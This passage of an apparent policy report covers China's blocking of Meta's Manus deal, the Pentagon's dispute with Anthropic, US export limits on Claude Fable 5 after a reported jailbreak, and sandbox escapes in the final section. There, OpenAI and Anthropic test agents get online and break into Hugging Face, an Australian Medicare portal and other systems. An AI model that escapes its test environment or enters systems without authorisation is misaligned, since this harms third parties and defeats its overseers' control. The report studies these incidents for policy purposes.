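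Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, said that neither Meta nor Manus had notified the regulators. If that is correct, Article 16 applies, and the office must first tell the parties to file by a deadline. It can order them to sell if they refuse. The one-sentence decision does not show whether the office told them to file.

After a filing, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal, 30 for a general review, and 60 for a special review if it thinks the deal may affect national security. These stages total 105 working days, or 21 weeks, and the office can extend the last one. The order came less than 16 weeks after the ministry's January statement, but the start date of the security review is not public.

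The parties may change or withdraw their deal during a review, and the office may approve it with conditions. Chambers infers that the order probably followed failed talks, because a regulator would usually discuss its concerns before banning a deal. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, gave this some support when he told CCTV that regulators had investigated, gathered evidence and consulted those involved.

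If the office finds a threat that conditions can't remove, it prohibits the investment. Under Article 12, parties that have already completed the deal must dispose of the shares or assets within a set period and return things to how they were before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so the parties can't appeal to a higher authority or a court.

O'Melveny and Chambers both attach weight to the word "project". They read the order as a ban on buying "the Manus project", which would suggest that the office was looking past the Singapore company to the technology and team behind it. The word is weak evidence for this, because in Xinhua's English version it refers to the purchase, as in "the Manus acquisition project", and could mean little more than "deal". But Chinese commentators also describe the review as one that "looks through" corporate structures.

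### The laws China did not use

The security review is the only law that China has publicly applied to the purchase. Officials or journalists have mentioned several others.

| Body of law | Public status | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Applied on 27 April | Needs a link to investment in China |
| Technology export control | Ministry promised an assessment; no published finding | No catalogue entry for AI agents |
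| Overseas investment rules | Ministry promised an assessment; no published finding | Depends on whether a Chinese company put money or technology into the Singapore one |
| Cross-border data transfer | Ministry reminded companies to comply | Depends on which data left China |
| Merger control | Press reports that officials considered it | Needs evidence of harm to competition and published reasons |
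| Tax and currency rules | Press reports only | Would not settle who may own Manus |

Chambers lists data transfer and mergers among the subjects China's commerce ministry promised to assess. In the translations in China Daily and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, the ministry promised to assess only export control, technology trade and overseas investment. Its spokesperson mentioned data and mergers only in a general reminder that companies must obey the law.

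Export control attracted the most attention early on. Cui Fan, a well-known Chinese trade law expert, had used his blog to call for an investigation before the ministry commented. But China's catalogue of restricted technologies, updated in July 2025, has no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. Morgan Lewis explains that the entry lawyers cite most often was written for recommendation algorithms and fits agents poorly. Chambers adds that the catalogue's controls on speech recognition and AI interfaces cover only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

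Enforcing the export rules would also have left Meta as the owner. O'Melveny points out that neither those rules nor the data rules let the government undo a change of ownership. The security review does, and it doesn't require a published explanation. The choice of law therefore reveals little about what worried officials most, because they would have used the security review whether their concern was technology, data or staff.

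### Four explanations for the order

All the explanations of the decision are inferred, because the office gave none. Many come from state-affiliated media and researchers at state institutes, and they probably reflect official thinking but don't bind the office. Several appeared only after the decision, when its defenders had a reason to make it look principled.

#### The agent's capability

Undoing the purchase doesn't fit the explanation that the agent itself alarmed the authorities. Manus stayed on sale throughout, and a change of owner would not have made an unsafe agent safer. In September the company announced that it was building products for the Chinese market. Manus's ability to do complicated work with little supervision might suggest such alarm, as might China's publication of its Opinions on AI agents eleven days after the order.

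Manus's agent was not obviously unique. Zhou Mi described it as a "manager" that divides a task among different language models, and he acknowledged that such systems now seem less novel. Manus relied partly on models from Anthropic, an American company. The agent's capability could explain why Manus was worth buying, but it is a weak reason to consider the agent dangerous in itself.

#### Data

Shen Ziying, a lawyer who specialises in security reviews, named three risks, which were data, technology and talent. She asked where the training data came from and whether stored user data included sensitive information from China. A Chinese business columnist quoted by Asia Times claimed that much of the data Manus processes comes from Chinese users.

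That claim is doubtful. Manus launched by invitation in March 2025 and had blocked Chinese internet addresses by the end of the summer, so it had only a few months to collect data from Chinese users. Data from the company's earlier work in Beijing might have mattered more, but no authority has described any. The office could also have approved the purchase on condition that Manus delete or return Chinese data. It may have tried to, but its talks with the companies are not public. On the available evidence, data was at most a supporting reason for the order.

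#### Strategic technology

Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks perhaps the most important reason for the order was China's wish to protect its position in advanced technology. He argues that officials may have seen Manus as a representative Chinese AI company whose sale would strengthen the United States at China's expense. Geopolitechs quotes Xu Shan, of a state research institute for information technology, as saying that Meta's purchase would have moved Manus's core technologies and team abroad.

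The evidence against the explanation that China was protecting technology is fairly strong if "technology" means something only Manus could build. In January, press sources said that its product was not core technology, and the export catalogue contained nothing that clearly matched it. The explanation works better if China was protecting the company as a whole, including its experienced engineers, early lead and paying customers. That would also explain why the office targeted ownership. But the order did not return the company to China, because its headquarters and more than 100 staff remain in Singapore.

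#### Stopping other start-ups from leaving

A government might block the sale of an ordinary company to discourage later sales of better ones. Zhou Mi made this argument on CCTV, warning that if the state ignored the Manus deal, more companies might build their product in China, move their legal home abroad and sell to a foreign buyer. Dylan Loh, an associate professor in Singapore quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), also saw the order as a signal that Beijing would step up scrutiny to stop losses of talent, technology, data and capital.

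The timing gives this some support. Chinese authorities took no public action when Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025, although its engineers and know-how left then, but the ministry responded ten days after the sale to Meta was announced. The sale had shown other founders that moving abroad could end in a payment of $2 billion or more.

State media insisted that the order did not restrict companies from going abroad, as in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with CCTV. The order could deter sales like Manus's without affecting ordinary expansion abroad, but founders would need to know how to tell the two apart.

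Deterrence and strategic value together explain the order best. They account for the attention to ownership, the ten-day response and the decision to act even though officials may not have considered the company's technology vital. How much each contributed is unknown, and a commentator who wants the order to serve as a warning has a reason to stress deterrence.

### Undoing a finished deal

The order could require Meta to give up its shares in Manus, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned. By April Meta had built Manus into some of its own tools. Former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore office, while Manus's founders reportedly could not leave China.

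Meta began unwinding the deal by separating the two companies' systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 June that Meta had put up a data firewall and told its staff to phase out Manus. Manus employees lost access to Meta's internal systems, and Meta's staff could no longer use the agent for company projects, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*.

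Stan reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy back the shares. About a week later, the news site The Information reported that early investors, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026). AFP later confirmed that founders and investors had bought the company, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026), but the parties have not disclosed the terms.

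Undoing the purchase put some users' data at risk. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent and that it had to delete some data created since 29 December 2025 "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", as quoted in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Affected users had until 23 August to download a copy, and a portal for restoring it opened two days later. An affected user who missed the email could have lost almost eight months of work.

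Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September. At the end of the month it released Manus 2.0 and a personal agent called Cue. On 8 October it announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Earlier press reports had suggested a valuation of about $4 billion, roughly twice the lower estimate of what Meta paid, but the company did not confirm it. Reports of the round do not name Benchmark among the investors.

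Lianhe Zaobao reported in early December that the two founders could travel again and that Manus still had its offices in Singapore, Japan and San Francisco. Xiao has set up a wholly owned software company in Beijing with registered capital of 1,000 yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司*. Manus has not disclosed its shareholders or how it divided intellectual property with Meta.

The second gap matters most for judging whether the order worked. If Meta kept a licence to Manus's software, or kept what its engineers had learned, part of the transfer that worried Chinese commentators has already happened. Meta launched Muse in the United States the same month Manus became independent, but nothing published so far shows that Muse uses Manus's technology.

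Both companies complied, although the buyer was American and the seller was in Singapore. Morgan Lewis explains that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on the parties' remaining ties to China. A buyer may depend on Chinese suppliers or revenue, and founders may have family in the country. A founder with no such ties who sold to a buyer with no business in China could probably ignore such an order.

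### How American law treats similar deals

The United States reviews both inbound and outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investment in American businesses. Since 2018 it has also covered some minority stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can examine deals that nobody reported, and the president can order the buyer to sell the business even after the deal closes.

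The closest parallel is TikTok, where the US government also reopened a completed deal because of who would control the technology and data. In November 2017 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, bought Musical.ly, an American app that became part of TikTok. Almost three years later the US government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. After years of dispute, and a 2024 law that would have banned the app unless ByteDance sold it, American investors took a majority of a joint venture in early 2026, leaving ByteDance with 19.9%.

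Chambers identifies two important differences between the TikTok and Manus cases. TikTok had American users, data and operations, so its link to the United States was much clearer than Manus's link to China by December 2025. The United States also published its reasons, while China's decision on Manus was one sentence long. Congress explained the TikTok law in a committee report, and when ByteDance challenged the law, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in a judgment that discussed TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

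The US outbound rule covers American investment in Chinese companies. It is narrower than some Chinese commentary implies, because it only requires investors to report certain deals and bans others. It classifies AI companies partly by how much computing power they use for training, so a firm that built largely on other companies' models could have argued that it was exempt.

Morgan Lewis thinks the Manus order has made it harder to argue that a relocated company falls outside the US outbound investment rule. Suppose an American fund wants to invest in an agent company that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore. Before April 2026, the fund's lawyers could argue that the company had cut its ties with China and the rule no longer applied. The Treasury can now reply that Beijing still claims the power to reverse the company's sale. A founder who leaves China to satisfy Washington may end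 up under both governments' rules.

China has also reportedly limited American investment in other AI firms. One measure affects share listings. Chinese start-ups often put a foreign holding company on top of their Chinese business, a structure known as a "red chip", which lets foreign investors buy in and later sell their shares on an overseas exchange. According to the law firm Withers, China's securities regulator is tightening its approach to these structures and pushing companies towards other ways of listing. Lianhe Zaobao cites reports that the regulator may stop approving overseas listings by such companies. Manus had considered listing in Hong Kong, but no news of the plan has followed.

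Lianhe Zaobao also reports that Chinese authorities blocked the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business because the business included operations in China. The two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale. Meta did not have this option because Manus's team and software could not be divided into Chinese and foreign parts.

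### The case for and against the order

Supporters can reasonably argue that a country that pays for universities, research programmes and infrastructure has an interest in the companies that grow out of them. Other governments use similar powers. Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren's *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (2026) defends the decision, but compares its abruptness to the last-minute halt of Ant Group's $34 billion share listing in 2020. Chambers adds that a large buyer may acquire a young company to remove a future competitor, which would hold back China's own industry.

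Meta and Manus could also have reduced their risk by consulting the office and then filing, as the Measures allow. The office then has 15 working days to decide whether a review is needed, so the companies might have learned within weeks that China objected, before they combined their staff and data. If they did skip the filing, they took a risk that a cautious buyer would probably have avoided.

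But the duty to file existed only if the purchase counted as investment in China, and the order gave no reason for treating it that way. Founders can't tell whether the decisive fact was the Beijing company, the engineers' nationality, where they wrote the first code, or the American buyer. Chambers, which is sympathetic to China's approach, concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough. Even a one-page published explanation would have made the order a better warning, because companies could have adjusted to it.

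The silence is more serious because there is no appeal, so a company that believes the office has its facts wrong cannot take the matter to a judge. The reported limits on the founders' travel, which no authority has acknowledged or justified, raise a separate objection because they put pressure on two people in a dispute over a company's shares.

O'Melveny expects the order to discourage cross-border AI deals involving companies of Chinese origin, wherever they are based. China may want that, but the order could also hurt China. Founders who fear that spending even an early year in Beijing will give the state a lasting say over any sale have a reason to start their companies elsewhere.

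## Governments that want to use the most capable agents, and to limit who else can

China intervened over Manus by reversing Meta's purchase of the firm, but a government that values a firm's agents highly enough can act even when nobody is buying the firm. It may want the agents for its own forces, fear what a rival could do with them, or want to examine them before anyone else does. In 2026 the United States acted for all three reasons, and its actions affected Anthropic most often.

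### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Anthropic objected to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced at the end of February that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

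A supply chain designation lets the department bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
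| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The government won on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the district court held that the designation was invalid under the statute, and also unconstitutional because the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) quotes the phrase "unlawful retaliation".

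The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a hostile motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought motive was irrelevant under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

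Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

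A commander has reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an instruction halfway through an operation, but the majority's reasoning extends well beyond Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every supplier of a language model trains it or depends on someone who did, and training always affects what a model will refuse. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing the department's terms, and the majority concluded that this refusal, rather than the company's public advocacy, had prompted the order.

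The department also skipped the notice and the chance to respond that FASCSA normally gives a company beforehand. Anthropic could have used that chance to argue that a milder measure would be enough, such as using Claude only for work away from active operations. The majority called skipping these steps a harmless error.

#### What the designation means for contractors

Suppose a company that manages spare parts for the air force uses Claude to write some of its software. According to Mondaq, it has no duty to remove Claude, or to certify that it has, until a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The department had already asked some contractors to certify, and had set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic. A careful contractor would probably drop Claude without waiting for a letter, so the designation could drive away Anthropic customers whom the department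 never contacts.

#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the company. They stressed that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, which they called "the hallmark of pretext".

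The timing shows that the decision came before the paperwork, but not that the department invented its concern, since officials can reach a sincere conclusion and document it badly. The signatories include Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, former national security advisers to Democratic presidents, although MeriTalk reports that others served under Republicans.

On 18 November the administration urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a firm forecast, but they show that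 the full court is willing to step in.

### Limits on who may use a model

While the Pentagon was trying to get Anthropic's models on its own terms, other parts of the government were worried about who else could get them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company chose to limit access to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences, at first about 50 and from 2 June about 200.

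Later in June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a version for the public, Fable 5. Fable has extra safeguards, and when a user asks about subjects such as cyber security or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Within days, a government order took both models offline.

#### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for all of them.

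Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security as a ground for the order but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government attributed the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic and the press.

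Anthropic called the flaw minor. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its faults, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same faults. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published nothing that would let anyone check its account. Anthropic's wider argument doesn't depend on the details of this flaw. If every model has narrow jailbreaks, as the company believes, a rule that withdraws a model over one of them would keep every advanced model off the market.

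The department eased the order on 26 June by letting selected American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, and lifted it on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither side has disclosed what technical changes, if any, the company made.

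The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose. Ghaffary and Eastland report that lawyers questioned whether export law allows it. Nobody tested the question in court because the directive ended after 18 days.

#### What companies chose and what the government required

The order affected OpenAI as well. In late June the company released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as a preview to partners the administration had approved, and said the government had requested this. It warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". OpenAI could legally have refused, but a competitor had just lost its two newest products overnight.

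In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level on the company's own risk scale, and restricted the model's strongest cyber features. No government has announced an order requiring the scale or the restriction. It is reasonable to infer that the events of June made caution more attractive, but nobody involved has given that as the reason.

| Model | Limit | Who decided |
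|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No foreign nationals; in practice, no users | Commerce Department, by binding order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, late June | Preview for approved partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Restricted cyber features | OpenAI, under its own safety rules |

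All four limits kept some customers from getting something they wanted, but a company could challenge only the export order in court. Only OpenAI can relax the restriction on Astra without anyone else's approval.

### Testing before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June, which he signed ten days before the Fable directive, also set up a way for the government to see models early. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how it is meant to work:

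1. A developer that wants to take part submits a model for evaluation.
2. Agencies measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. If the model scores above a threshold, which is also classified, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

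Every step is voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* explains, and the testers can't stop a launch because of a bad result. An official said in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Because the test is secret, developers can't calculate their scores as they can calculate whether they exceed the compute thresholds in European and state laws. They also can't plan around the test's threshold or easily dispute a result. The secrecy has a practical justification, because a published cyber benchmark would show attackers what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to get the scores they wanted.

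The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank or security company could benefit greatly from being on the list, and a firm could be harmed by being left off. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such arrangements could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

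The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a launch, whereas the EU's AI Office has a legal power to demand access.

Anthropic's experience shows that voluntary testing guarantees little to either the developer or the government. The company says that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that nobody found a method that worked broadly. The Commerce Department still acted within days of the release. Testers can miss a flaw, or judge it tolerable when another department does not. The order of 2 June disclaimed any power to license models, but the disclaimer covered only the part of the order in which it appeared and did not affect export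 law. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). Anthropic was therefore subject to something close to a licensing requirement for 18 days.

Governments test for their own benefit as well as to protect the public. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and the same executive order created a Treasury-led clearing house to coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of fixes. A month of early access gives the government time to repair its own systems and gives its security agencies a first look at a capable tool.

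### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. The administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI and sometimes for AI in general.

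Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the following:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
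| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord's second commitment comes closest to a rule on agents, since only a model that can act can enter a system without authorization. Such breaches during testing had alarmed officials over the summer.

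The accord's deadlines are early compared with Illinois's, which will not require independent audits of large developers until 2028. But the Illinois requirement is legally binding, whereas a signatory that missed a deadline in the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The companies also hire their own auditors, and none of the published commitments requires them to publish the findings. An audit could still improve a company's controls, but it would tell outsiders much less about whether those controls work.

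On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which now deals with the companies. It is led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Trump said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

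Trump told the force to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its world lead, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. Clayton must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to an opinion piece in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which quotes the phrase. One small body is therefore responsible for both the industry's success and the dangers of its products. Its head also runs agencies that have strong reasons to want the best models for themselves.

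### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to start what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

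The two presidents met for the third time that year in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the aims Bessent set out for the dialogue before the trip. The two governments want to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

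Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so it is one government's account of a conversation. "Take part" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine-generated list of 200. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

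The dialogue places no duties on companies and has not ended the restrictions each side uses to protect its own position. Each government wants the other to be careful with the technology while it tries to get ahead. Washington still limits China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors. Beijing ordered Meta to give up Manus in April and has not publicly ruled out intervening in similar deals.

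### Can a government oversee a firm it needs?

A government that depends on a firm's product may go easy on the firm, or it may use its regulatory powers to get better terms as a customer. Either would be bad oversight. Defenders of close ties between governments and firms reply that officials learn how a product works by using it, and that a large customer can get changes that a distant regulator could not.

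The Pentagon case supports the worry about leverage. One court found that the designation was retaliation for speech, while the other found that it was not, but only because a refused contract term had prompted it. Even if the second court is right, Hegseth applied a law about sabotage and manipulation to a company that disagreed with him over how its product should be used. The Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, but it went further and restricted what its contractors could buy. As the former officials warned in their brief, other developers may conclude that a safeguard the department dislikes could lose them much more than one contract.

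There is less evidence that governments are lenient towards firms they need. The former officials point to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, but the department kept defending the designation in court. Commerce withdrew Anthropic's newest models even though federal agencies were likely users.

The rules for the industry as a whole are lenient. Trump put off signing an earlier version of the June order because he thought it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China. The draft had reportedly allowed the government 90 days with each model, the companies had asked for 14, and the final order allows 30. Under the accord, the companies are to supervise themselves. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told reporters that voluntary frameworks are "not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases, according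 to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. Governments seem to put pressure on a single supplier they depend on, but to set weak rules for everyone when they depend on an industry's success.

The Fable episode is the best evidence for the defenders' reply. In 18 days the Commerce Department got Anthropic to promise to act on security risks and cooperate over future models, which is faster than most regulators manage. OpenAI also had to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do and were not simply continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

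But the department's bargaining power came from export law, not from being a customer. Its technical knowledge is hard to assess, since the report that set off the order apparently came from a company, after the government's own testers had spent weeks on the model. Neither side has published the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises made Fable safer or mostly let both sides end an expensive dispute.

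Although Anthropic lost its models to the order, it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Aguirre also wants a blocking power. A statute could require published reasons, a deadline and an appeal, and could give the decision to an agency that does not buy the product. It would not settle how closely judges check claims about national security. The D.C. Circuit panel excused the department for skipping a procedure that a statute required.

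## How incidents caused by agents led to official inquiries

The Commerce Department acted in June because of a reported weakness in a model. By the autumn, officials in Australia, Europe and the United States were asking about things that agents had already done. Some agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training had entered other organisations' computer systems, and in one case the company took almost two months to notice.

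### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other online services, but that OpenAI found no wider effects there.

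OpenAI (2026) dated the attack to 11–13 July in its technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day.

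OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments.

### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

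The agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records or credentials. The direct harm therefore seems to have been small.

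OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it.

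| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI contacts the victim | About 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July (day 5), OpenAI on 21 July (day 10) | By 24 September (day 97) |
| First official step | House members ask OpenAI for logs by 24 August (day 44) | Services Australia starts checking on 11 September (day 84) |

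The gap between the Medicare break-in and the email is sometimes given as 84 days, counted from 18 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave that date for the access. It was still 18 June in California when the agent broke in, so the count probably mixes two time zones.

Finding one break-in among billions of runs is hard, which may excuse much of the 54-day delay. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to defend. A victim that misses a break-in depends on the AI firm to find and report it. Services Australia did not know about the June attack until OpenAI told it, whereas Hugging Face's own staff noticed the July one.

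### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* adds that Claude accessed the internet during the tests, as OpenAI's agents had done.

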